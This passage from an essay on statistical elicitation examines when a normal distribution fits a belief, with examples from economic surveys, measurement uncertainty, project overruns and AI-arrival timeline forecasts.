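A good fit to averaged probabilities also tells us little about individuals. If one forecaster has a long upper tail and another a long lower tail, their average can be symmetric. Even the averages are not always symmetric. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, fitted both a normal distribution and a skewed Student t to averaged answers from 142 quarterly surveys between 1981 and 2020. The skewed curve brought little benefit on average, but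 it seemed to fit better during the Great Recession of the late 2000s, when the tails mattered most. Growth forecasts mostly had a longer lower tail, and inflation forecasts usually had a longer upper one. Skewness caused only by careless reporting would probably not have such a consistent direction.

Bassetti and colleagues show four individual forecasts, chosen to illustrate common features of the data, and neither a normal nor a beta distribution fits most of them well. In 2019, one forecaster gave no probability to growth of between −1% and 1% in 2020, but some probability to a fall of 1–2% and more to growth of 1–3%. The forecaster may have been thinking of two scenarios, a recession and a continued expansion, with little in between. In late 2008, another put 80% of the probability for the next year's inflation in the lowest bin, apparently fearing deflation. Fitting a normal would put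 probability in the first forecaster's gap, and would require guessing how far the second forecaster thought inflation might fall.

In earlier work on individual forecasters, *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) had already used other distributions instead of the normal. They fitted beta distributions, which can be skewed in either direction, and used triangular distributions for forecasters who put probability in only one or two bins. They found that most forecasters' best guesses were close to the centre of their distributions, but when the two differed, the best guess tended to be more favourable to the economy. An analyst who centred a normal on a forecaster's best guess would therefore sometimes make the forecast more optimistic than the forecaster's own probabilities imply.

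There is also evidence that an individual's skewness can be mostly noise. In *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, Vansteenberghe (2024) studied a similar survey by the European Central Bank, in which forecasters spread their probability over nearly six bins on average. He concludes that skewness calculated from so few bins is too noisy to show the direction of risk on its own. He therefore keeps the skewness only when it points the same way as the forecaster's median, for example when someone who expects inflation above the bank's target also has a longer tail on the high side. This supports some scepticism about a single lopsided answer, but he checks the skewness against the median instead of assuming that the belief is symmetric.

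Researchers still use normals for individual forecasters when a survey doesn't record the whole distribution. Since 2014, the top inflation bin in the US survey has been "4% or more", so a forecaster who uses it doesn't indicate how far above 4% inflation might go. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) estimates the missing tail by fitting a normal to the bin edges for forecasters who used at least three bins. Adding a missing tail is a weaker assumption than overriding one the forecaster described.

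Bassetti and colleagues offer a compromise between imposing a normal and ignoring the argument for it. They model each belief as a mixture of two normals, with a prior that favours a single one. The prior probability that the second normal has a weight of a quarter or more is only about 20%, but clear enough answers can outweigh this. The model also uses information from similar forecasters, which reduces the influence of one person's odd rounding. An analyst who thinks a quantity is probably a sum could likewise treat the normal as a starting point that the expert's answers can overturn.

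### Adding up the parts

If the argument for a normal distribution is that the quantity is a sum, the analyst can ask the expert to estimate the parts and then compare their total with her direct answer. Suppose a head nurse gives 80, 100 and 130 as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for next week's admissions. When asked where the patients come from, she names five sources. The analyst asks for her median and quartiles for each source and fits a curve to them, with these results.

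| Source of admissions | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Planned operations | 30 | 3 |
| Injuries | 20 | 5 |
| Heart disease and strokes | 15 | 4 |
| Breathing problems | 25 | 8 |
| Everything else | 10 | 4 |

He also asks whether news about one source would change what she expects of the others. She says it wouldn't, so the variances add up to 130 and the standard deviation of the total is 11.4. Her distribution for breathing problems is lopsided, with a skewness of 1.5, and the other four are symmetric. If source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the variance and has skewness $\gamma_i$, the skewness of the total is

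$$\sum_i w_i^{3/2}\,\gamma_i.$$

Breathing problems account for 49% of the variance, so the total has a skewness of about 0.5. Its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are about 86, 99 and 115. The nurse's answers about the parts imply about a 1% chance of more than 130 admissions, but she said 10% when asked directly, so her two sets of answers cannot both be right.

The analyst shows her the difference and asks what explains it. She may say that she had imagined a bad week in every department at once, and that 115 is more reasonable. With her agreement, the analyst then replaces her direct answer with the sum, which a normal distribution would describe fairly well except in the upper tail. Or she may say that a flu outbreak would increase breathing problems, heart attacks and general admissions together. Then she was wrong to call the sources independent, and the analyst should ask about flu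 separately before adding up the rest. She may also have forgotten a source, or made her ranges for the parts too narrow.

This procedure has its own biases. O'Hagan describes a 1978 experiment in which people gave probabilities for various reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers replaced some of the listed reasons with a single category for all other problems, people gave higher probabilities to the remaining reasons. A nurse who works through a list of sources may similarly neglect whatever the list leaves out. O'Hagan also notes that researchers have hardly tested whole elicitation methods against each other with real experts, so there is little evidence on whether adding up the parts is usually more accurate than asking directly.

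If the nurse stands by the 130 but can't explain it, the analyst should not assume that the sum is correct, because her direct answer may reflect something neither of them thought to list. He can give the hospital's bed planner both distributions, one with a 1% chance of more than 130 admissions and the other with a 10% chance, and explain that the difference is unresolved.

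## How the argument has fared in measurement and project planning

Like the analyst who worked with the head nurse, measurement laboratories and project planners routinely list the parts of an uncertain quantity, judge the uncertainty in each part and add the parts up. Many then assume that the total has a normal distribution. This assumption is most likely to hold in measurement, where errors are usually tiny compared with the quantity and laboratories can study many of the errors separately.

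### How laboratories add up uncertainties

JCGM's 2008 guide distinguishes two ways to evaluate an uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated readings, while a Type B evaluation uses judgement based on evidence such as calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications and experience with similar instruments. Both give a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of a probability distribution. In a Type B evaluation this distribution expresses a degree of belief, so laboratories are in effect eliciting belief distributions from their own staff.

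In one of JCGM's examples, a machinist thinks there is a 50% chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. If his belief is normal, these limits are his quartiles, which lie 0.67 standard deviations either side of the mean. The standard uncertainty is therefore 0.04 / 0.67, or about 0.06 mm. If someone can give only the lowest and highest possible values, JCGM assumes a rectangular distribution between them, and the standard deviation is its half-width divided by $\sqrt{3}$.

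To combine these uncertainties, JCGM uses the same straight-line approximation that converted the causes of a steel part's strength into megapascals. Suppose the result is $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the inputs are independent, with standard uncertainties $u(x_i)$. The combined standard uncertainty, $u_c$, then satisfies

$$u_c^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u(x_i)^2.$$

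In one of the guide's worked examples, a laboratory compares a 50 mm end gauge, a block used as a reference for length, with a standard of the same nominal length. The laboratory finds that the gauge is 215 nanometres longer. Four sources of uncertainty matter in this comparison.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty, in nanometres | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the standard | 25.0 | 62% |
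| Difference in temperature between the two blocks | 16.6 | 28% |
| Measured difference in length | 9.7 | 9% |
| Difference in how much the two blocks expand with heat | 2.9 | 1% |
| Total | 32 | 100% |

The temperature figure in the budget is based on a judgement. The two blocks should be equally warm, but the laboratory thinks they could differ by up to 0.05 °C either way, with every value in that range equally likely. This gives a standard uncertainty of 0.029 °C. A 50 mm block grows by about 575 nanometres per degree, so the resulting uncertainty in length is 16.6 nanometres. Only about 3% of the total variance comes from the laboratory's own repeated readings, and the rest comes from certificates and judgement.

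### When the guide allows a normal distribution

JCGM considers a normal distribution reasonable under four conditions:

- The result depends on a significant number of inputs with well-behaved distributions, such as normal or rectangular ones.
- These inputs contribute comparable amounts to the total uncertainty.
- The straight-line approximation is adequate.
- The total uncertainty is itself well estimated.

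A laboratory that meets these conditions can report a range of plus or minus twice the combined standard uncertainty with about 95% confidence, or three times for about 99%. The conditions largely match those in Adamczewski's phrase. The straight-line approximation makes the result a sum, and the requirements on the inputs ensure that the sum has many small contributions. Independence is not one of the listed conditions, but JCGM includes it when stating the central limit theorem and gives a separate formula for correlated inputs.

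The condition about a well-estimated total deals with an unknown spread, which gives a belief distribution heavier tails than a normal. JCGM measures this with the degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution, and asks for more than about 10. For a Type B evaluation the number comes from another judgement. If someone thinks a standard uncertainty $u$ could be wrong by $\Delta u$, its degrees of freedom are roughly

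$$\nu \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta u}{u}\right)^{-2}.$$

An uncertainty that is reliable to within 25% has 8 degrees of freedom, and one that is reliable to within 50% has only 2. The uncertainty in the temperature difference between the blocks has 2, but the other uncertainties are better known, and the combined uncertainty has 16. With 16 degrees of freedom, the 99% range for the gauge's length is 93 nanometres either way, compared with 82 for a normal distribution.

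The gauge does not really meet the condition that contributions be comparable, because the standard accounts for 62% of the variance. A normal still works fairly well, since the uncertainty on the standard's certificate itself combines several sources and is probably close to normal. The flat distribution for temperature accounts for 28% of the variance and gives the total an excess kurtosis of only about −0.1. If the uncertainty about the standard had also been flat, the excess kurtosis would have been about −0.6.

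JCGM's supplement to the guide recommends simulating the result by repeatedly drawing random values for every input when the straight-line approximation is poor or the result's distribution is clearly neither normal nor Student t. The latter can happen if an input's distribution is skewed or one non-normal input dominates.

One of its examples adds four independent rectangular errors, three with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 10. The large error accounts for 97% of the variance. A normal distribution gives a 95% range of ±19.9, while simulation gives ±17.0. In doubtful cases, JCGM advises laboratories to run both calculations and compare the endpoints of the ranges. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the whole set of documents, calls the 2008 method a simplified approach and simulation the "gold standard"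 for checking it.

A simulation can include only the sources of uncertainty that somebody has listed. A systematic effect, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, doesn't average out over repeated readings. JCGM points out that a laboratory cannot allow for a systematic effect it hasn't recognised, although the effect still contributes to the error. A stated uncertainty also doesn't cover mistakes in recording or analysing data. Even if nobody has overlooked anything, JCGM warns, ranges with 99% confidence or more are especially hard to justify because we know little about the tails of the input distributions.

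### How often measurements disagree

The physicist David Bailey tested stated uncertainties on a large scale. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from nuclear physics, particle physics, medical research and comparisons between laboratories. Every quantity had at least five measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. The true values were mostly unknown, so he compared the measurements with one another. For each pair of measurements $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the same quantity, with standard uncertainties $u_i$ and $u_j$, he calculated

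$$z = \frac{|x_i - x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2}}.$$

For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, and their combined uncertainty is 5, so the ratio $z$ is 2. If errors were independent and normal, and laboratories stated their uncertainties correctly, $z$ would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and would exceed 5 in about 6 pairs out of 10 million.

| Data | Share of pairs with $z$ above 2 | Share with $z$ above 5 | Value of $z$ that 95% of pairs stay below | Degrees of freedom of the fitted Student t |
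|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | no limit |

In the comparisons between laboratories, disagreements of more than five standard uncertainties were about 200,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. Of the many kinds of curve Bailey tried, Student t distributions fitted best by far, with so few degrees of freedom that they were close to the Cauchy distribution. However, researchers judged the typical size of their errors quite well. Bailey estimated that the central part of the error distribution was between 0.7 and 1.3 times as wide as they had stated, depending on the field.

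Some simple explanations for the tails do not work. If every laboratory had understated its uncertainty by the same factor, the distribution of $z$ would be wider but still normal. Selective publication can't explain them either, because with normal errors it would take millions of rejected studies to leave one false result at five standard deviations. The problem also affects newer measurements, since 93% of the data from comparisons between laboratories were less than 16 years old. The participants also didn't know what value to expect or what the others had found.

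### Errors that nobody listed

Bailey's explanation is that many measurements contain unnoticed mistakes or systematic effects. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. Even at a careful laboratory like NIST, values for several nuclear half-lives disagreed with other measurements for years, until staff found that a ring holding the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

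The most famous case is Newton's gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. In *Why outliers are good for science* (2018), Bailey compares measurements of it with the official value and finds that they differ by more than five standard uncertainties 17% of the time. Germany's national measurement institute published a result in 1996 that was 65 standard uncertainties away. Finding the probable cause, in the electrical properties of a new component, took eight years.

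Even when such errors are rare, they can make large misses much more likely. Suppose that every measurement has a normal error whose standard deviation equals the stated uncertainty, and that one in 100 also has an unnoticed error with a standard deviation ten times as large. The chance of missing the true value by more than twice the stated uncertainty rises only from 4.6% to 5.3%, but the chance of missing it by more than five times the stated uncertainty rises from 6 in 10 million to about 6 in 1,000. The unnoticed errors account for half of the total variance.

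Bailey also offers a model of why the tails follow a Student t distribution. Laboratories look for hidden problems by changing the equipment, the procedure or the people and checking whether the results still agree. A large error is more likely to show up in these checks than a small one, but some large ones escape. He assumes that the chance of an effect of size $t$ is proportional to $1/t^{\alpha}$ before any checks. After $N$ independent checks, the remaining errors approximately follow a Student t distribution with

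$$\nu = N - 1 + \alpha$$

degrees of freedom. The small values in the data would mean that laboratories make very few truly independent checks. This is plausible, because repeated measurements usually share people, instruments and assumptions. The model's starting assumption is harder to verify. Bailey supports it by noting that the sizes of power cuts, software errors and industrial accidents follow similar power laws, but this doesn't show that hidden measurement errors do.

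This is all consistent with the central limit theorem, which describes the sum of the contributions in a laboratory's budget. That sum may well be close to normal, but the actual error also includes contributions missing from the budget, and in the worst cases one of these is far larger than everything listed. Bailey's curves pool thousands of measurements, so they don't show that any particular laboratory's errors have heavy tails. But a reader who sees only a result and its stated uncertainty can't tell whether it contains a hidden error. Her belief distribution should allow for both possibilities, which makes it a mixture with heavier tails than a normal.

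She could use a curve closer to a normal if she knew the laboratory had a good record. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as mass and length, the differences were much closer to normal, following a t-distribution with about 10 degrees of freedom. Under that distribution, about 1 difference in 1,900 exceeds five standard uncertainties, which is still roughly a thousand times the rate under a normal. When the same laboratories did chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, the degrees of freedom fell to about 2.

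Close agreement can also be misleading. Bailey gives the example of Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge with oil drops in 1913. Over the following decade, he and his current and former students published more results that agreed with the first. A new method using X-rays later gave different values, and by 1936 it was clear that Millikan had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Agreement among the oil-drop results could not reveal the error because they all depended on that figure, which nobody had treated as a shared unknown.

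### PERT and the normal distribution for project length

Most projects happen only once, so planners rely on expert judgement more than laboratories do. PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, turns judgements about separate tasks into a normal distribution for the length of a whole project. The US Navy and its contractors developed it for the Polaris missile programme and described it in a 1959 paper.

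An expert gives three durations for each task: an optimistic one, $a$, a most likely one, $m$, and a pessimistic one, $b$. PERT converts them into a mean and a standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{b-a}{6}.$$

The method assumes that each task's duration follows a beta distribution between the optimistic and pessimistic limits. The formula for $\sigma$ is based on the normal distribution, where nearly all the probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean. PERT's formulas for the mean and standard deviation are therefore slightly inconsistent. Beta distributions that match its formula for the mean at every value of $m$ have standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.19 times the range, while PERT always uses 0.167. This inconsistency is small compared with PERT's other problems.

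The planner next finds the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks with the longest expected duration. The planner adds the means along this path to get the project's expected length and, assuming the task durations are independent, adds the variances to get its variance. The planner then appeals to the central limit theorem to treat the total as normal.

Suppose a hospital is building a new ward, and its project manager gives these estimates in weeks.

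| Task | Optimistic | Most likely | Pessimistic | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 7 | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Permits | 2 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 2.00 |
| Foundations | 3 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 1.33 |
| Main structure | 8 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 2.00 |
| Wiring and plumbing | 5 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Inspection | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

The most likely durations add up to 36 weeks, but the means add up to 41, because most of the tasks could run late by more than they could finish early. The variances add up to 16, so the standard deviation of the total is 4 weeks. Under a normal distribution, the chance of finishing within 36 weeks is only 11%, and so is the chance of taking more than 46. PERT therefore already improves on adding up the most likely durations.

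The normal shape is also reasonable here under PERT's assumptions, and the method's serious faults come from what it leaves out. If the tasks were independent and followed beta distributions, their total would have a skewness of only about 0.2, even with just six tasks.

One of these is parallel work. While builders work on the ward, the hospital also has to recruit nurses and buy equipment, and the ward can't open until all three tasks are finished. The opening date is therefore the maximum of three finishing dates. Suppose the tasks are independent, and recruitment and purchasing, like the building work, each take 41 weeks on average with a standard deviation of 4. The chance that all three finish within 41 weeks is then one in eight, while PERT, which is based on only one path, gives one in two. The expected opening date moves from week 41 to about week 44.

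Operations researchers pointed out this bias in the early 1960s. It always makes the expected finish too early, because the project isn't finished until its last path is. The effect is smaller if one path is clearly the longest. For example, if recruitment and purchasing each took 37 weeks on average, the chance of opening after week 46 would be about 13%, close to PERT's 11%.

The assumption that tasks are independent is another weakness. A poor contractor, a shortage of electricians or a change in the hospital's plans could delay several tasks at once. If every pair of building tasks had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the total would be 6.1 weeks instead of 4. The total's distribution might also stop being normal, because its shape would depend partly on the shared causes of delay.

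The experts' ranges may be too narrow as well. PERT treats the optimistic and pessimistic durations as near-certain limits, but people find extreme values hard to judge. If the manager's limits were closer to her 10th and 90th percentiles, they would be about 2.6 standard deviations apart instead of 6. The standard deviation of the total would then be about 9.4 weeks.

This table shows how each change affects the chance of a late opening, assuming for simplicity that each path has a normal distribution and that its mean stays at 41 weeks.

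| Assumption | Chance of taking more than 46 weeks | Chance of taking more than 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PERT | 11% | 1.2% |
| Three equal, independent paths | 28% | 3.6% |
| One path, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks | 21% | 7% |
| One path, with limits that are 10th and 90th percentiles | 30% | 17% |
| Three independent paths, each with a correlation of 0.3 between its tasks | 50% | 20% |

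If the three paths also shared causes of delay, they would tend to finish late together, and having several of them would matter less. A planner can simulate all this by drawing the shared causes first, then the task durations, and taking the finishing time of the slowest path. As in measurement, the result still leaves out tasks and problems that nobody thought to list.

### How far real projects overrun

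Records of finished projects show how large the total error can be. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and the rest from companies. They divided the actual cost by the estimated cost for the 4,677 projects that had both.

The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0, so projects came in under budget about as often as over it. But the mean was 1.8 and the standard deviation 8.5, because a few projects went far over budget. The worst was a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would give a project a 42% chance of having a negative cost.

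Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the 495 projects, about 11% of the total, that cost more than twice their estimate. The density at a ratio $x$ of actual to estimated cost is proportional to $x^{-2.3}$, so the chance of exceeding $x$ is proportional to $x^{-1.3}$. Increasing the ratio tenfold therefore divides this chance by about 20, which means about 1 in 20 of these projects would cost more than 20 times their estimate. The distribution has infinite variance.

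The power law fitted clearly better than a lognormal distribution, but the point at which the tail began and the number of projects in it varied widely when the researchers repeatedly resampled their data. Ratios above 10 were even more common than the fitted curve implied. The researchers also discuss an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company, which took about twice as long as estimated on average. A lognormal fitted those projects' ratios of actual to estimated duration. Neither result supports a normal distribution. A lognormal would suggest that delays multiply, and a power law makes extreme overruns even more likely than a lognormal does.

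The sample is not random, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part and the data exclude cancelled projects. The researchers think both facts make the record look better than it should. The estimates also reflect more than belief. Organisations set these budgets through internal negotiation, usually presented them as the most likely cost and added little for contingencies. Some of the overruns may therefore reflect office politics or the choice of the wrong summary figure, although neither could easily account for a project that cost 280 times its budget.

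Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the heavy tail comes from links between the parts of an IT system. When parts depend on one another, fixing one can create problems in others, which then need fixing too. Their computer simulations showed that such chain reactions can produce very large overruns, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that it was the cause in these projects. If the explanation is right, large IT projects violate the theorem's independence condition because of how engineers build them, and dividing the work into more tasks would not help.

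These ratios describe many projects, but a planner needs a belief distribution for one. She may know that hers is simpler than most, or that her team has finished ten like it on budget. Without such evidence, the record of similar projects is a better guide to the tail than the sum of her task estimates, because it includes the effects of problems their planners had not foreseen.

How well an organisation's overruns average out over many projects depends on the tail of their distribution. If the variance were finite, averaging over 100 independent projects of equal size would reduce the spread to a tenth of that for one project. If the tail followed the fitted power law, the total would approach a non-normal stable law, and averaging would reduce the spread only to about a third.

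## Why the arrival date of an AI ability is rarely such a sum

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. Forecasters often split the wait into stages and add up their lengths. The central limit theorem justifies a normal distribution for the total only if there are many stages, none of them dominates, and the forecaster can learn nothing about the later stages from how long the earlier ones took.

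### A few long stages

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an ability requires four research breakthroughs, one after another. Each wait averages three years and follows an exponential distribution, like the remaining stays of the hospital patients. The total of $k$ independent waits of this kind, all with the same average, follows a gamma distribution with

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

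The total time for four stages has a skewness of 1, and its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 5.2, 11.0 and 20.0 years. A normal distribution with the same mean (12 years) and standard deviation (6 years) would give a 2.3% chance that the ability arrived before today. Reducing the skewness to 0.1 would take 400 stages, but forecasters rarely list more than about ten.

This is a reason to use a gamma distribution for a timeline, but only if the stages are independent and the forecaster knows how long each takes on average. In practice she is usually very unsure of these averages. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) shows how much this matters. It accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more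 cheaply. One of its two methods starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds seven gaps between that achievement and a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

They simulated the first gap, which concerns the length of tasks that AI can handle, and gave each of the other six a lognormal distribution. The table shows Lifland's estimates for those six. The last column gives the share of their total variance that each gap would contribute if the six were independent.

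| Gap | Median, in months | 80% range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 46% |
| Reaching the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 41% |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 8% |
| Handling complex codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 4% |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | under 1% |
| Running several projects at once | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | under 1% |

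Two of the six gaps supply nearly 90% of the variance. The feedback gap has a median of 6 months but a mean of about 21, and its skewness is about 46. Reducing the skewness to 0.1 would require summing about 200,000 independent gaps of that shape.

The forecasters also made the gaps positively correlated, because if one of these abilities is hard for an AI to acquire, the others probably will be too. They could add the gaps partly because they chose to define each milestone as everything in the previous one plus a new difficulty. This guarantees that the gaps follow one another, whereas a real company would work on all of these abilities at once.

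### Growth towards a threshold

Other models treat an ability as something that arrives once AI developers have enough "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these factors multiply, a forecaster's belief about effective compute in a given year might be roughly lognormal. Her belief about the date is a different matter. If effective compute is $C_0$ today and grows at a rate $g$, and the ability requires an amount $R$, then the wait $T$ satisfies $C_0e^{gT} = R$, so

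$$T = \frac{\ln(R/C_0)}{g}.$$

If a forecaster knew the growth rate and her belief about the requirement were lognormal, her belief about the date would be exactly normal. This is probably the best justification for a normal timeline, and it doesn't require the date to be a sum of many stages.

The problem is that everything else in the calculation is divided by the growth rate. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an earlier forecasting tool, used an estimate that spending on large training runs had grown by between 26% and 151% a year from 2015 to 2022. A tenfold increase takes 10 years at the slower rate, 2.5 years at the faster rate, and 5 years at a rate midway between them in proportional terms. The same proportional error in the growth rate can therefore delay the date by 5 years or bring it forward by only 2.5. Growth may also slow down, and Epoch's model allows for this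 with a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency, whose height has a lognormal distribution.

The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. With newer data, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than expected.

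The other method in *Timelines Forecast* extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this "time horizon" by how long the same tasks take people. In early 2025, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten working years, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The central limit theorem might seem to apply if each doubling contributes a similar amount of time to the total.

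At his median of 4.5 months per doubling, the wait is about 6.1 years. But his 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, and because he was estimating the long-term trend, an error would affect every doubling. This uncertainty alone gives the wait an 80% range of 3.4 to 12.2 years. If the length of each doubling varied independently with the same range, the errors would partly cancel and the 80% range for the wait would be only about 6 to 8.5 years.

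Lifland also gave a 45% chance that doublings would continue at a constant pace, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the waits are 6.1, 3.1 and 14 years respectively. His 80% range for the required time horizon, from one month to 1,200 years, corresponds to between 9 and 23 doublings. Three unknowns therefore matter far more than the number of doublings, and the calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

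### Alternative routes and necessary conditions

Developers may also have several possible routes to an ability, any one of which would be enough, such as enlarging current systems or inventing a new way for AI to learn. The arrival date is then the earliest of the routes' dates. If three independent routes have exponential waits that average 30 years each, the wait for the first success is also exponential and averages 10 years. As with the first patient to leave the ward, adding more routes would not produce a bell curve.

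Necessary conditions have the opposite effect, because the ability has to wait for the last of them. If it needs enough chips, electricity and training data, and each has an independent exponential wait averaging six years, the expected arrival is 11 years away, with a skewness of about 1.5. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead suggests a bottleneck of this kind, in which the automation of coding could have to wait for AI with better judgement and alignment (a tendency to do what its developers intend), even if AI's technical skill keeps improving.

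### When AI speeds up its own development

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so each stage can shorten the ones after it. If every completed stage doubled the speed of research, the four stages of three years each would instead take an average of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 years. The first stage would then account for 75% of the variance, and the skewness of the total would rise from 1 to 1.5.

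Adding more stages would hardly bring the total closer to a normal distribution. An endless series of them would take six years on average, and the total would still have a skewness of about 1.48. The later stages are too short to offset an unusually long or short first stage, so the Lindeberg condition fails however many stages there are.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, and it affects all the later stages together. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by 8.5, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. In the simulation, research accelerates gradually as AI crosses the gaps, but a coding error made this happen too early. In one example, research halfway to a superhuman coder ran at 3.06 times normal speed instead of the intended 1.87. The forecasters estimated that the error moved the median arrival date by about nine months.

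Delays can also cause further delays. The simulation halves the growth of computing power from 2029, on the assumption that companies can't keep increasing their spending so quickly. If the early gaps take until 2029 to cross, the remaining ones take longer too.

### A date that may never come

Some forecasters think there is a real chance that the ability will never arrive. A normal distribution can't represent this, since it puts all of its probability on definite dates. If a forecaster gives a 15% chance of never, her distribution has no 90th percentile, mean or standard deviation. An analyst could still fit a curve to her dates, assuming the ability does arrive, but would have to state the 15% separately.

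Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" allows for this possibility and, unusually, assumes very little about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers his estimate of that chance after every failure. In one of Epoch's examples, the estimate for the next year starts at 1 in 100 and falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failed years.

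The consequences for the arrival date are easy to work out. In the version of the model that Davidson mostly uses, if the chance for the next year is $1/N$ and that year fails, the chance for the following year is $1/(N+1)$, and so on. Multiplying the chances of failure over $m$ years gives

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N}{N+1}\cdots\frac{N+m-2}{N+m-1} = \frac{N-1}{N+m-1}.$$

With $N = 200$, the median wait is 199 years and the 90th percentile is 1,791 years. If the forecaster knew that the chance was 1 in 200 every year, the median would be 138 years, the 90th percentile would be 459 years, and the tail would be exponential. Because she is uncertain about the chance, the tail is so heavy that the expected wait is infinite.

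Davidson repeated the calculation with trials defined by growth in research effort and in computing power, which are increasing much faster than the calendar advances. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. With equal weight on the three definitions, his forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and only about 20% by 2100. Requiring several separate achievements made little difference to the results. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the method ignores how close existing systems are to AGI.

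### What could move every stage at once

The forecaster can see most clearly that the independence condition fails by considering what news would change her mind. A fall in investment would slow chip purchases and hiring, and reduce the number of experiments researchers can run. A shortage of chips or electricity, or strict regulation, could also delay most stages. She may also be unsure whether current methods are good enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in December 2025 that two limitations of these methods seemed especially plausible: AI systems didn't keep learning as they worked, and they needed far more data than people do. If either proved fundamental, it could delay many abilities at once.

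The project's own revisions show how one piece of news can affect several inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason for the change was that the results of new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, supported a faster trend in time horizons. Because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The numerator in the formula for $T$ therefore fell and the denominator rose, partly for the same reason.

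In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when an automated coder would arrive in three ways, using trends in time horizons, in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. The dates were similar, which they found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods relied on the same model of how computing power, researchers and automation drive progress, so the dates could agree even if that model was wrong.

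Such an error seems to have become apparent three months later. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

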